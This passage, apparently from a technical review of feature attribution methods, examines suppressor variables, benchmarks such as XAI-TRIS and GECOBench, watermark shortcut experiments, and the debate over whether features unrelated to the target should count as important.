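| Linear | 0.03 | 87.9% | 0.02 | 100% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 85.8% | 0.04 | 89.2% |
| Rigid | 0.575 | 88.9% | 0.375 | 99.5% |
| XOR | 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 100% |

The network was more accurate with correlated noise in every task, even though the signal was weaker in three of them. Clark and colleagues suggest that suppressors may have helped. A network can predict the correlated noise in a pixel from the surrounding pixels and subtract it. Some of these pixels lie inside the shape, though, so suppressors may not account for the whole gain.

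The study compares 16 attribution methods on three measures. If n pixels are informative, precision is the share of the n top-scored pixels that are informative. Importance mass accuracy is the share of the total importance that falls on informative pixels. The earth mover's distance measures how much importance would have to move, and how far, to match the informative pixels. Clark and colleagues convert it into a score with a maximum of 1. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) adopts the same three measures for a prototype benchmarking platform.

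These measures treat suppressors very differently. Suppose a method puts all its importance on one pixel at the edge of a shape. Moving that importance to the next pixel, just outside the shape, reduces mass accuracy from 1 to 0 but changes the earth mover's score by only about 0.01, since the largest possible distance in the image is 89 pixels. Importance placed on suppressors close to a shape therefore hardly affects the earth mover's score, although mass accuracy penalises it in full. In the example with five instruments, permutation importance has a mass accuracy of only 0.33, while spreading importance evenly over all five features would give 0.80.

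Clark and colleagues found that popular methods often did no better than random scores or edge-detection filters, which only mark sharp changes in brightness and use neither the model nor the label. Attributions also differed considerably between networks trained on the same task.

Attribution methods performed worse with correlated backgrounds than with uncorrelated ones, as Clark and colleagues had predicted. They present the scores as box plots and don't give a number for how much each method's performance fell. The comparison also doesn't isolate the harm done by suppressors, because signal strength and network accuracy usually changed along with the background. The XOR task comes closest to a fair comparison, since signal strength was 0.1 for both backgrounds and accuracy was nearly perfect.

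The XOR task has a different problem. Clark and colleagues write that its set of important pixels matches the definition in *Scrutinizing XAI*, which requires each important feature to be statistically associated with the target. But the four combinations of bright and dark shapes are equally common, so each pixel in the T or the L is bright half the time in both classes. Like each coin in the earlier example, each pixel is therefore uninformative by itself, and a strict application of the SAP would leave no important pixels. The benchmark's set is more sensible, but it is based on where the researchers put the signal rather than on the SAP.

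### Brain scans with artificial lesions

To test a more realistic case, Oliveira and colleagues took MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice, either all round or all irregular. Networks had to tell the two kinds of image apart, and the lesions served as the ground truth for judging the attributions. Because the lesions were partly transparent, the brightness of the surrounding tissue could help a network work out what lay underneath, which would make that tissue a suppressor.

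They pre-trained VGG-16, an image network from 2014, on either ImageNet photographs or MRI slices labelled by the person's sex, then retrained different numbers of its layers on the lesion task. Accuracy exceeded 90% except when they retrained only the first few layers. They scored seven attribution methods with the same precision measure as *XAI-TRIS*, using 2,371 images that all the networks had classified correctly.

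The precision of the attributions ranged from very good to very poor across images for every method, even when the network was accurate. Retraining more layers generally improved precision. Networks pre-trained on photographs classified the lesions more accurately than those pre-trained on MRI slices, but among networks of similar accuracy, every method produced more precise attributions for those pre-trained on MRI slices.

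It is unclear how many of these errors involve suppressors, because Oliveira and colleagues say only that their design may produce suppressors, and they had no version of the images without them. At least one error seems to have another cause. With networks pre-trained on photographs, a method called deconvolution highlighted a regular grid across the brain, which is more likely to be an artefact of the method than a sign of what the network used.

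### Sentences that differ only in gender

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) did something similar with text. They collected 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia plot summaries of classic novels and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each. A model has to identify the version, so the altered words are the ones known to be informative. They changed every gendered word in one dataset and only the words that refer to the subject in the other, where "She touches the heart of her aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his aunt".

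The tests used versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, with different parts retrained. These versions had an accuracy of at least 98.7% on the dataset where all gendered words had changed, and between 90.2% and 98.8% on the dataset where only the subject had. For most attribution methods, mass accuracy stayed below 0.25 on the subject-only dataset but was often above 0.25 on the all-words dataset.

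The datasets differ partly in how many words count as correct. In the sentence about the aunt, two of the seven words are correct if only the subject changes, and three if everything does. Spreading the importance evenly over the words would therefore score 0.29 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. Integrated gradients did beat random scores on both datasets and was consistently the best method for BERT.

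Wilming and colleagues give two possible reasons for the remaining errors: suppressors, and gender stereotypes BERT learned in pre-training. Two results give some support to the second. Retraining BERT's embeddings, the layer that turns words into numbers, improved the attributions without much change in accuracy, and almost every method gave better attributions for a small model with no pre-training than for BERT.

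The benchmark doesn't isolate suppressors, but they could plausibly occur in the subject-only dataset. In the invented sentence "He visits the aunt and gives her a book", the word "her" refers to the aunt, although it usually suggests a female subject. A model could use "aunt", which is the same in all three versions, to discount "her". An attribution method that highlighted "aunt" would then score lower even though the model uses that word.

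### What counts as an error?

That problem affects all four benchmarks, which count any importance outside the answer key as a mistake, whether or not the model uses the feature. Suppose we add to the invented example a sixth instrument that records only noise and has a weight of zero in the model. One attribution could put half of its importance on the four informative features and half on the suppressor, x5. Another could put the second half on the sixth instrument instead. Both have a mass accuracy of 0.5, but the first matches the sizes of the model's weights exactly, while the second wrongly assigns importance to a feature that the model ignores.

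Uncorrelated backgrounds help to separate the two kinds of error. When each pixel's noise is independent of its neighbours', an optimal network does not use pixels outside the shapes. If an attribution method marks those pixels as important, either the method is wrong or it is correctly showing that the network has overfitted to noise. Only the additional errors that appear with correlated backgrounds can be due to suppressors.

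A method can also score well without explaining the model. The best scores in *GECOBench* came from a baseline that measures the covariance between words and labels without using BERT. Wilming and colleagues use it as an upper bound, which is reasonable for testing whether highlighted words are related to the target, but it can't show whether BERT relies on stereotypes.

None of the four benchmarks scores the faithfulness metrics against the known informative features. Oliveira and colleagues argue that criteria such as faithfulness encourage methods to highlight suppressors, and a small calculation supports this claim. The table compares three attributions for the five-instrument model, using the infidelity values derived earlier.

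| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Mass accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | 0 | 0.5 |
| The suppressor's weight only | 0.030 | 0 |
| The informative features' weights only | 0.040 | 1 |

The attribution with perfect mass accuracy has the worst infidelity. It is also proportional to the activation pattern, so the method that performs best on the linear benchmark would have the worst infidelity here. This is one invented model, so it doesn't show how often the two kinds of measure disagree in practice.

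Research since 2025 has built on these benchmarks and so far supports their main finding. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, reused *XAI-TRIS* and the lesion images to test PatternLocal, a method designed to ignore suppressors, and report fewer false positives than with existing methods. They also give a nonlinear example small enough to check by hand:

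> x1 = s1 + d,  x2 = s2 − d,  x3 = d,  y = sign(s1 · s2)

The best classifier uses the sign of (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3), which removes the distractor d from both informative readings. The gradient of this product is s2 for x1, s1 for x2 and s1 − s2 for the suppressor x3. Since s1 and s2 are independent and equally variable, the gradient for x3 is on average about 1.4 times as large as that for x1 or x2. In simulations with a smoothed version of the classifier, Gjølbye and colleagues found that LIME and a version of SHAP also gave x3 substantial importance.

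The evidence is still narrow. Haufe co-authored all four benchmarks and the PatternLocal paper, and the most recent pre-trained model in any of the benchmarks is BERT. Wilming and colleagues caution in *Scrutinizing XAI* that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ between fields. They recommend that anyone applying an attribution method first test it on simulated data that resemble their own.

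## Can attributions tell a suppressor from a confounder in photographs?

Attribution maps don't reliably separate suppressors from confounders in photographs. In a 2026 experiment, five methods highlighted a watermark almost as strongly when it was unrelated to the class as when it was a shortcut. They highlighted it even more strongly in networks trained without watermarks, which suppression can't explain. Adding or removing the watermark and recording the model's predictions works better, but only if someone already suspects the watermark.

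### The horse watermark

The best-known success of attribution methods is the discovery of a copyright tag in photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a Fisher vector classifier, an older design based on statistics of small image patches, with a neural network pre-trained on ImageNet. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, they were about equally good at finding horses, with average precisions of 80.5% and 81.6%. The network's LRP heatmap marked the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's marked the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which the benchmark's users had overlooked for years.

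The heatmap showed Lapuschkin and colleagues where to look, but they established the shortcut by editing images. When they removed the watermark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the watermark made almost no difference to the neural network's prediction or heatmap. People often cite this case as proof that heatmaps show what a model has learned, even though the edits were better evidence than the heatmap. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), for example, treats high relevance on the horse watermark as confirmation that another network, VGG16, uses the same shortcut.

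### Confounded and balanced watermarks

The horse tag is a confounding watermark, so a model that relies on it fails once the tag and the class no longer occur together. A watermark that is equally common in every class can't cause that failure. It may be useful as a suppressor, because it alters the pixels underneath, and a model that detects it in the background can correct for it in the pixels that show the animal. Mistaking this for a shortcut and forcing the model to ignore the watermark could make a sound model worse.

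In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) created both situations with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They used a translucent watermark, a logo with some text, that covers about 12% of the pixels. In the confounded version of the data, the watermark appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version it appears on half of each, and in the third version it appears on none. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the average AUROC, the chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

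| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks do worst on balanced data, where half of the cats have a mark that suggests "dog". They lose less when there are no watermarks, probably because the missing cue shifts every picture towards "cat", which disturbs their ranking less. The balanced networks do equally well on all three test sets, so they have no shortcut to fix.

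### What the heatmaps showed

Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps for each test picture with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture, so a ratio of 1 means pixels in that area are no more important than average. The table gives the ratios for watermarked pictures, averaged over cats and dogs. Gradient SHAP is an approximation of SHAP, and the other two new names are variants of LRP.

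| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Clark and colleagues summarise these ratios as about 2, though deconvolution's ratio is well below that. An edge filter that doesn't use the network scores 1.7. Without the watermark, the same area scores between 1.0 and 1.2.

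The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while the choice of confounded or balanced training data explained only 2% to 3%. The latter figure slightly understates the effect of training, because it includes pictures without a watermark, where training makes little difference. The rise in the ratio when the watermark is added is 12% to 29% smaller in the balanced networks than in the confounded ones. So training affects the ratio on average, but a user with one network and one heatmap has nothing to compare the heatmap with.

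The results don't fit the idea that attributions mainly follow information about the class. The watermark's position was fixed, so in the confounded data its absence was a clue to "cat" just as its presence was a clue to "dog". The area where the watermark would have been should therefore have scored highly too, but it didn't. Attribution methods generally have trouble with absent features, though, which weakens this argument a little. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that methods often picked up the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even when nothing else in the picture could predict the label.

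Suppression doesn't explain the results either. If it did, the balanced networks, which could have learned to correct for the watermark, would have scored higher than the networks trained without it, but they scored lower. Novelty would explain why the networks trained without the watermark scored highest, but not why the ratio was also high in the other two groups. Clark and colleagues conclude that the main cause is salience, meaning high pixel values or strong local contrast in the test picture itself. They add that information and novelty may also contribute.

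### Inverted colours and lightness

The watermark brightens the picture, and in the usual encoding bright pixels have high values. Clark and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the encoding reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The networks classified the pictures about equally well with either encoding. But with gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area instead of raising it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal in the confounded and balanced networks and no visible shift in the others. With deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the area's importance.

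The earlier formulas suggest why. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and LRP score a pixel by its weight times its value. This watermark changes a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to about 0.85, which raises the product by 70% if the weight stays the same. With the encoding reversed, the same pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.15, and the product falls by 70%. The watermark is equally conspicuous to people in both cases. "Salience" is therefore a somewhat misleading name for the effect on these methods, which seems to depend mostly on which colour is encoded as zero.

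In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and measured the importance of the lightness channel relative to the average importance of hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the confounded version relied on lightness, since their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data.

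Darkness and brightness were equally good clues in the confounded data, so an attribution method that tracked information should have given lightness more importance in both dark and bright pictures. Only deconvolution did this. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both for the confounded networks and showed no such difference for the other networks, as it should. The other four methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whichever data the network had trained on.

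### How far does the salience explanation go?

Clark and colleagues also say that the attributions are largely independent of the model, but this goes further than their experiment can show, partly because the balanced watermark is only a possible suppressor. The balanced networks' steady AUROC shows that they coped with the watermark, but they could have done so by subtracting it or by ignoring the pixels it covers. If they subtracted it, some of the importance it received is what these methods normally assign to a suppressor, but the experiment can't show how much.

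The networks trained without watermarks are also a poor substitute for a model that ignores watermarks. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the pictures had a watermark, and to 0.85 when most of the dogs and few of the cats had one. The second drop suggests that the unfamiliar mark pushed pictures towards "cat". A heatmap that highlights the watermark may therefore correctly reflect its influence on the output, but this is not a sign that the network learned a shortcut.

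Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used a better control in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs with artefacts such as a text tag. They counted a network as normal only if adding an artefact switched fewer than 10% of its predictions to any given class. They then compared heatmaps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

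For dog breeds, the four attribution methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 when the network relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 when it didn't. For hand X-rays, the ranges were 0.65 to 0.81 and 0.46 to 0.61. A visible tag can dominate a heatmap even when it hardly affects the network's decisions, but in the X-rays the scores were clearly higher when the network relied on the tag.

Other evidence suggests that some attributions follow the model. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to bird photographs and added an artefact that matched the label, so an accurate network had to use the artefact. When the artefact was a watermark, SHAP gave it a larger share of the importance as the network became more accurate, and a smaller share when the birds were also informative. Most other combinations of method and artefact showed no clear trend. In the horse case, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the same LRP-αβ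 settings as the 2026 experiment, but the neural network's heatmap didn't highlight the tag. Their network was pretrained on ImageNet, while Clark and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and tested only one architecture per experiment.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) finds a similar problem with scores for whole concepts rather than pixels, in networks that classify skin lesions. Two established methods, probes and concept activation vectors, flagged artefacts that a network had not learned to use. The paper's own method gave those artefacts almost no importance, and its score for a shortcut rose as the network relied on it more.

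### What a removal test would add

Clark and colleagues tested attribution methods, not removal tests. A removal test could help separate a suppressor from a confounder, but the result depends on whether it removes all of the watermark or only part of it.

In the two-feature example, let x1 be a pixel on the animal and x2 a pixel in the background, and treat the watermark as something that adds the same amount to both. Pasting it onto a picture leaves x1 − x2 unchanged, so a model that corrects for the watermark perfectly gives the same output as before. A model that treats the watermark as a sign of "dog" changes its output. Scrambling only the background pixels makes the correcting model subtract the wrong amount, as shuffling x2 did earlier. In idealised form, the two tests together separate three cases:

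| Role of the watermark in the model | Paste in the whole watermark | Scramble only its background part |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Output moves towards one class | Accuracy falls |
| Suppressor | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Ignored | Little change | Little change |

Pixel flipping resembles the second test, so it can't distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor. The edits to the horse and car pictures resemble the first test. Real networks will correct less perfectly than this, and an unfamiliar watermark can itself shift the output, so it also helps to count how often the watermark appears in each class of the training data.

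All of this requires someone to suspect the watermark first. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing predictions with and without a known artefact, but point out that nobody can anticipate every artefact in a dataset. Heatmaps are meant to reveal the unsuspected ones, and sometimes they do. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped heatmaps by similarity and found that their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the inconspicuous plain blue padding at the edges of the pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. Users may not do as well without this kind of grouping. In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation and found that none led people to clearly reject defective models unless those people had been warned about possible artefacts.

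Comparing heatmaps from different networks could reduce false leads, because it cancels whatever comes from the picture alone. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) takes the difference between an object's importance in a network that needs it more and its importance in one that needs it less. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts when one compares networks that have the shortcuts with networks that don't. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks a picture's regions by importance and compares the ranking with those from two other networks, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute.

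This last approach requires knowing which attribute to balance, but not where the shortcut is in the picture. If the shortcut is a known watermark, it is easier to tell the networks apart by their accuracy than by their attributions. On balanced test data, the confounded and balanced networks in the 2026 experiment have AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.89, while the attribution method that separates them best gives ratios of 2.0 and 1.7 for the watermark.

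## Should a feature unrelated to the target ever count as important?

A feature unrelated to the target should count as important if we want to know what the model depends on, but not if we want to know what is related to the target. Much of the dispute over the SAP arises because people want to know one of these things and get a score that measures the other. The SAP's proponents are right that most users of attribution methods want to learn about the target. But they go too far in calling the SAP necessary for all the usual purposes, because a fault in a suppressor can ruin a model's accuracy, and some real causes of a target have no association with it on their own.

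### The case for the SAP

Haufe and colleagues consider what people hope to do with importance scores and argue that each use assumes the SAP.

People use importance scores to check a model against expert knowledge. A radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis more if the model had based it on tissue that the radiologist also considers cancerous. But if the scores highlight healthy tissue that the model uses to correct for the scan's exposure, the radiologist might reject a model that works well.

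Researchers also hope to use attribution scores to make discoveries. If a model predicts a disease from thousands of genes, they may run experiments on the genes with the highest scores. If one of those genes is a suppressor, they would be looking for a link to the disease that doesn't exist.

Finally, people use scores to choose interventions. When a rejected loan applicant is told that a higher salary would help, people usually assume that it would make the applicant more likely to repay, not just raise the model's score. That assumption fails for a suppressor. In the earlier glucose example, a larger breakfast lowered the predicted risk of diabetes for a given reading. A counterfactual explanation could report this correctly, and the patient could take it as advice to eat more.

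The SAP would rule out that recommendation, but the others could still be wrong. For example, a symptom is associated with its disease, but Haufe and colleagues point out that treating the symptom need not affect the disease.

All of this depends on how people read the scores, and Haufe and colleagues' evidence for that is mostly developers' promises. LIME's developers, for instance, described a doctor who sees that a flu prediction is based on sneezing and headache and can then decide whether to trust it. If misreading is the problem, a clearer label might help, since "the model's accuracy depends on this feature" is true of a suppressor. But the radiologist can't act on that label without knowing whether the patch is associated with cancer.

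### A protected attribute in a hiring model

Haufe and colleagues' most persuasive example is a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute, such as sex or race. The model may use the attribute because it carries information about job performance, or it may use it to remove the attribute's influence from other features, so that the output no longer depends on the candidate's group.

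Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose job performance follows the same standard normal distribution for men and women, but the employer's test gives men five extra points for reasons that have nothing to do with the job:

> test score = 50 + 10 · performance + 5 (men only)

The model subtracts 5 from men's scores and recommends everyone whose score then reaches 60. The weight on sex alarms the employer, who deletes it. The new model subtracts the average correction, 2.5, from everyone's score.

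| Model | Men recommended | Women recommended | Effect of changing only the entry for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects for sex | 15.9% | 15.9% | 5 points |
| Ignores sex | 22.7% | 10.6% | None |

A score based on the function alone would give sex importance in the model that treats equally able men and women alike, but not in the one that doesn't. A score that satisfies the SAP wouldn't reveal the problem either, because sex is unrelated to performance and so gets zero for both models. To find the problem, the regulator has to check whether sex is associated with the model's output, which is the case only when the model doesn't correct for sex.

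Some rules, though, are about the function itself. US law prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. According to Shanklin and colleagues, a 2026 change to the credit rules kept this prohibition but removed the "effects test", which concerned practices whose effect is to harm a protected group. An auditor enforcing a rule against different treatment needs to know that changing the entry for sex moves the score by five points, whatever the reason for the correction.

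The opposite problem arises when a model has no access to the attribute but uses a proxy for it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate and mentions redlining, where a feature such as neighbourhood takes the place of race. Marginal SHAP gives race a score of zero if the function doesn't use it, while conditional SHAP can give race a nonzero score because it is correlated with neighbourhood. A fairness audit in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both kinds of SHAP value for four prediction tasks based on US census data.

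### The case for reliance on the model

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat a model as a technical system whose inputs cause its output. Causal relations outside the computer are irrelevant for this purpose. They therefore distinguish a feature's true value from the number the model receives, which can be different.

Janzing and colleagues' main example is a model that outputs x1 and ignores x2, where x2 is always a copy of x1 and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Conditional SHAP gives x2 a score of ¼ when both features are 1 and −¼ when both are 0. They count these scores as errors because the function doesn't depend on x2. The scores are consistent with the SAP as long as x1 is associated with the target, since x2 is then associated with it too.

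They also compared the two versions of SHAP on simulated data and on smartphone sensor recordings, and marginal SHAP came closer to the true contributions. But they used linear models and defined the true contribution as the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly what marginal SHAP computes. The result follows from the definition, so it can't persuade anyone who rejects the definition.

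The distinction between features and inputs is more useful because it explains an apparent contradiction. For a near-identical version of the smallest example, Haufe and colleagues write that intervening on x2 wouldn't change the model's output. This is correct if the intervention changes the disturbance itself, since both instruments record it and the model subtracts it, but wrong if it changes only the number that the second instrument sends to the model.

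Instruments do fail, and correlations in new data can differ from those in the training data. In the worked case with two features, the model's accuracy then changes as follows:

| What happens to x2 after deployment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| It works as in training | 96.9% |
| The sensor sticks at its average value | 86.8% |
| The sensor sends unrelated readings with the usual spread, or the two noises stop correlating | 80.9% |
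| The correlation between the noises changes from 0.8 to −0.8 | 74.4% |
| The sensor sticks at a value of 1 | 74.1% |

The 80.9% is the model's accuracy when we shuffled x2, since shuffling also destroys its correlation with x1. A model trained on x1 alone would be 86.8% accurate in every row. The two-feature model remains the better choice until x2 is unrelated to x1 in about 63% of the examples.

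An engineer deciding which sensors to monitor, or whether to include x2 at all, needs a score that reflects this risk. A method that satisfies the SAP would give x2 a score of zero, and so no reason to monitor it. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know which features a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones. But they also list diagnosing models among the purposes that require the SAP, and finding out that a model will fail if a sensor fails is surely a diagnosis. Their claim holds for the narrower task of checking whether a model's features are related to the target.

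### Loans and genes

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither version of SHAP is preferable in general. They recommend marginal SHAP, which is "true to the model", for understanding a particular model, and conditional SHAP, which is "true to the data", for learning about the world through the model. They support this with two experiments.

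In one experiment, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the company LendingClub to predict defaults. For each applicant, they replaced the features with the highest SHAP scores, up to ten of them, with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the features were chosen by marginal SHAP than by conditional SHAP. This was guaranteed, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is the change that results from setting it to its average. The experiment illustrates well what a rejected applicant might want, but it isn't independent evidence for marginal SHAP. An applicant who only wants the loan may also be satisfied with advice to change a suppressor, but the bank wouldn't be, because the change wouldn't improve the chance of repayment.

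The other experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and created an artificial drug response by summing their activity and adding noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP at each position in the ranking, because it spread credit to genes that the lasso had left out. Chen and colleagues got similar results with marginal SHAP by switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing conditional SHAP took six hours.

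Conditional SHAP is called "true to the data", but it doesn't satisfy the SAP because it still credits suppressors, as the earlier comparison of methods showed. The gene experiment couldn't reveal this because no other gene improves the prediction once the 40 are known.

The purpose doesn't always determine which version of SHAP to use, either. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional SHAP for risk management because marginal SHAP tests the model on combinations of features that never occur. But Chen and colleagues recommend marginal SHAP for credit risk.

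### The dispute over brain maps

Neuroscientists had a version of this argument several years earlier. They often train a classifier to tell from brain recordings what a person is seeing or doing, then plot its weights as a map of the brain. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* contrasts two uses of such a classifier. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function originates, while a paralysed patient communicating through a brain-computer interface needs the most accurate reading of their mental state. A channel that only cancels noise makes the patient's reading more accurate, but its weight could mislead the surgeon about where the function originates.

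Weights can also be too low. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) points out that an informative voxel (a small volume in a brain scan) may get a weight of zero if other voxels are enough for the task and the training method penalises large weights.

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, accept that classifiers use channels unrelated to the task, but they don't see this as a defect. They recommend combining two models. An encoding model predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, and each feature is relevant if it is associated with the condition on its own. A decoding model predicts the condition from brain activity, and a feature is relevant if it still helps once all the others are known. If the experimenters choose a stimulus at random and then record the brain, the combinations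 have these meanings:

| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus, direct or indirect |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect of the stimulus |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides "brain state context" |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context |

A feature that provides only context is a suppressor. Weichwald and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers used such a feature to infer that gamma oscillations, a fast brain rhythm, influence the sensorimotor rhythm. The researchers assumed that they had observed all the relevant causes. A suppressor can thus lead to a discovery, although one about its relation to another feature and not to the target.

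Weichwald and colleagues also agree with the 2014 paper that people draw false conclusions from decoding models, but they blame careless interpretation rather than the models. Both sides give much the same practical advice, which is to test a feature's association with the target separately, because the decoding result alone doesn't show whether the feature is an effect or only context.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, measured how often the problem occurs. They took recordings from electrodes in the brain of one epilepsy patient at rest and divided them into trials of two imaginary conditions. In one condition, they added an artificial signal to between 2 and 38 of the 38 usable channels, at 1 to 8 times the variability of the background. They trained two kinds of classifier and counted a false positive when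 a channel without the signal ranked among the top channels.

False positives occurred only when the signal was weak, and they seldom reached the top ten. The researchers concluded that weight maps can sometimes be trusted, but that it isn't easy to tell when. They also tested each channel separately for a difference between the conditions, the kind of test the SAP requires. This test produced false positives too, at signal strengths above 4.

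This is reassuring for people who look only at the largest weights in a map, at least in data like these, but it doesn't show that strong signals remove suppression. In the two-feature model, the ratio of the optimal weights depends only on the noise, so a stronger signal doesn't reduce the suppressor's relative weight. The false positives probably disappeared because the classifiers penalise large weights and cancelling noise helped little once the signal was strong. A stricter threshold or more data would also reduce the errors of the separate tests, whereas more data wouldn't reduce a suppressor's optimal weight to zero.

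### Two switches and a scrambled answer

So far, the features unrelated to the target have only cancelled noise. But features can also be unrelated to the target one at a time and determine it together, like the earlier pair of coins. A hallway light with a switch at each end is an everyday example. Write each switch position as −1 or +1, let fair coins set the switches, and let the light be on (+1) when they match:

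> y = x1 · x2

Neither switch alone is associated with the light, but a model that uses both always predicts it correctly. An attribution that obeys the SAP must still give both switches zero importance, which leaves no feature to account for the model's accuracy.

Martin and Haufe use the product of two coin flips to argue that judging features one at a time is not enough. They code each flip as 0 or 1, but then each flip is associated with the product, because a 0 guarantees a product of 0. Coding the flips as −1 and +1 fixes the example, because each flip of a fair coin is then independent of the product, even though the two flips together determine it.

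The same thing happens in the nonlinear example by Gjølbye and colleagues. In that example, x3 cancels a distractor in x1 and x2, and the label is the sign of s1·s2. If s1 and s2 are symmetric around zero, none of the three features is associated with the label on its own. The strict SAP therefore can't distinguish x1 and x2, which contain the signal, from the suppressor x3.

One could repair the SAP by applying it to groups. A feature would count as important if it belonged to a group that is associated with the target and no smaller part of that group is associated with it. The two switches pass this test together. The suppressor in the two-feature example fails because x1 is associated with the target on its own. In the example by Gjølbye and colleagues, x1 and x2 pass and x3 fails.

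This repair works in all three cases, but it can't work in general. Imagine a survey with an embarrassing yes-or-no question, where a fair coin decides whether to reverse each answer. Let y be the true answer, x2 the coin and x1 the recorded answer:

> x1 = y · x2, and therefore y = x1 · x2

The last equation is the same as the one for the light. In both cases, the same four combinations of x1, x2 and y occur, each a quarter of the time. The coin has nothing to do with the respondent's opinion and only lets the model undo the scrambling, so it is a suppressor, whereas each light switch is a cause of the light. No statistical criterion can distinguish the two cases, however much data we collect, because the variables have the same distribution in both.

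Martin and Haufe address the interaction problem by adding causal knowledge. Their method, cc-Shapley, evaluates each feature in a context set by intervention instead of observed. It gives both light switches the same credit, x1·x2/2. In the survey, it gives that credit to the recorded answer and zero to the coin. This seems right, but it requires knowing the causal diagram.

It also means that the method doesn't always obey the SAP. Martin and Haufe prove that it does when the variables are independent only where the causal diagram implies it. Causal researchers call this assumption faithfulness, which is unrelated to the faithfulness of explanations. The light violates it, because each switch affects the light but is independent of it. Weichwald and colleagues make the same assumption, and applying their rules to the light anyway would classify the switches as context rather than causes.

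Interactions are not the only way to violate the assumption. Suppose doctors give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients, and the drug works. To use another invented example, let s be the severity of the illness before treatment and e the part of the dose that is unrelated to severity, both independent standard normal variables:

> dose = s + e,  severity after treatment = s − dose/2

Each unit of the drug lowers the final severity by half a unit. But substituting the dose, s + e, gives a final severity of (s − e)/2, which is statistically independent of the dose. Patients who get larger doses tend to be sicker, and this exactly offsets the drug's benefit. The dose is a suppressor by the definition used here, because it is independent of the target and improves predictions based on s.

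Haufe and colleagues mention medication in intensive care as something people hope to identify with importance scores. In this example, the SAP would require a score of zero for a drug that works. A defender can reply that such an exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but even an approximate one could leave an association too weak for a score based on it to identify the drug in a small sample.

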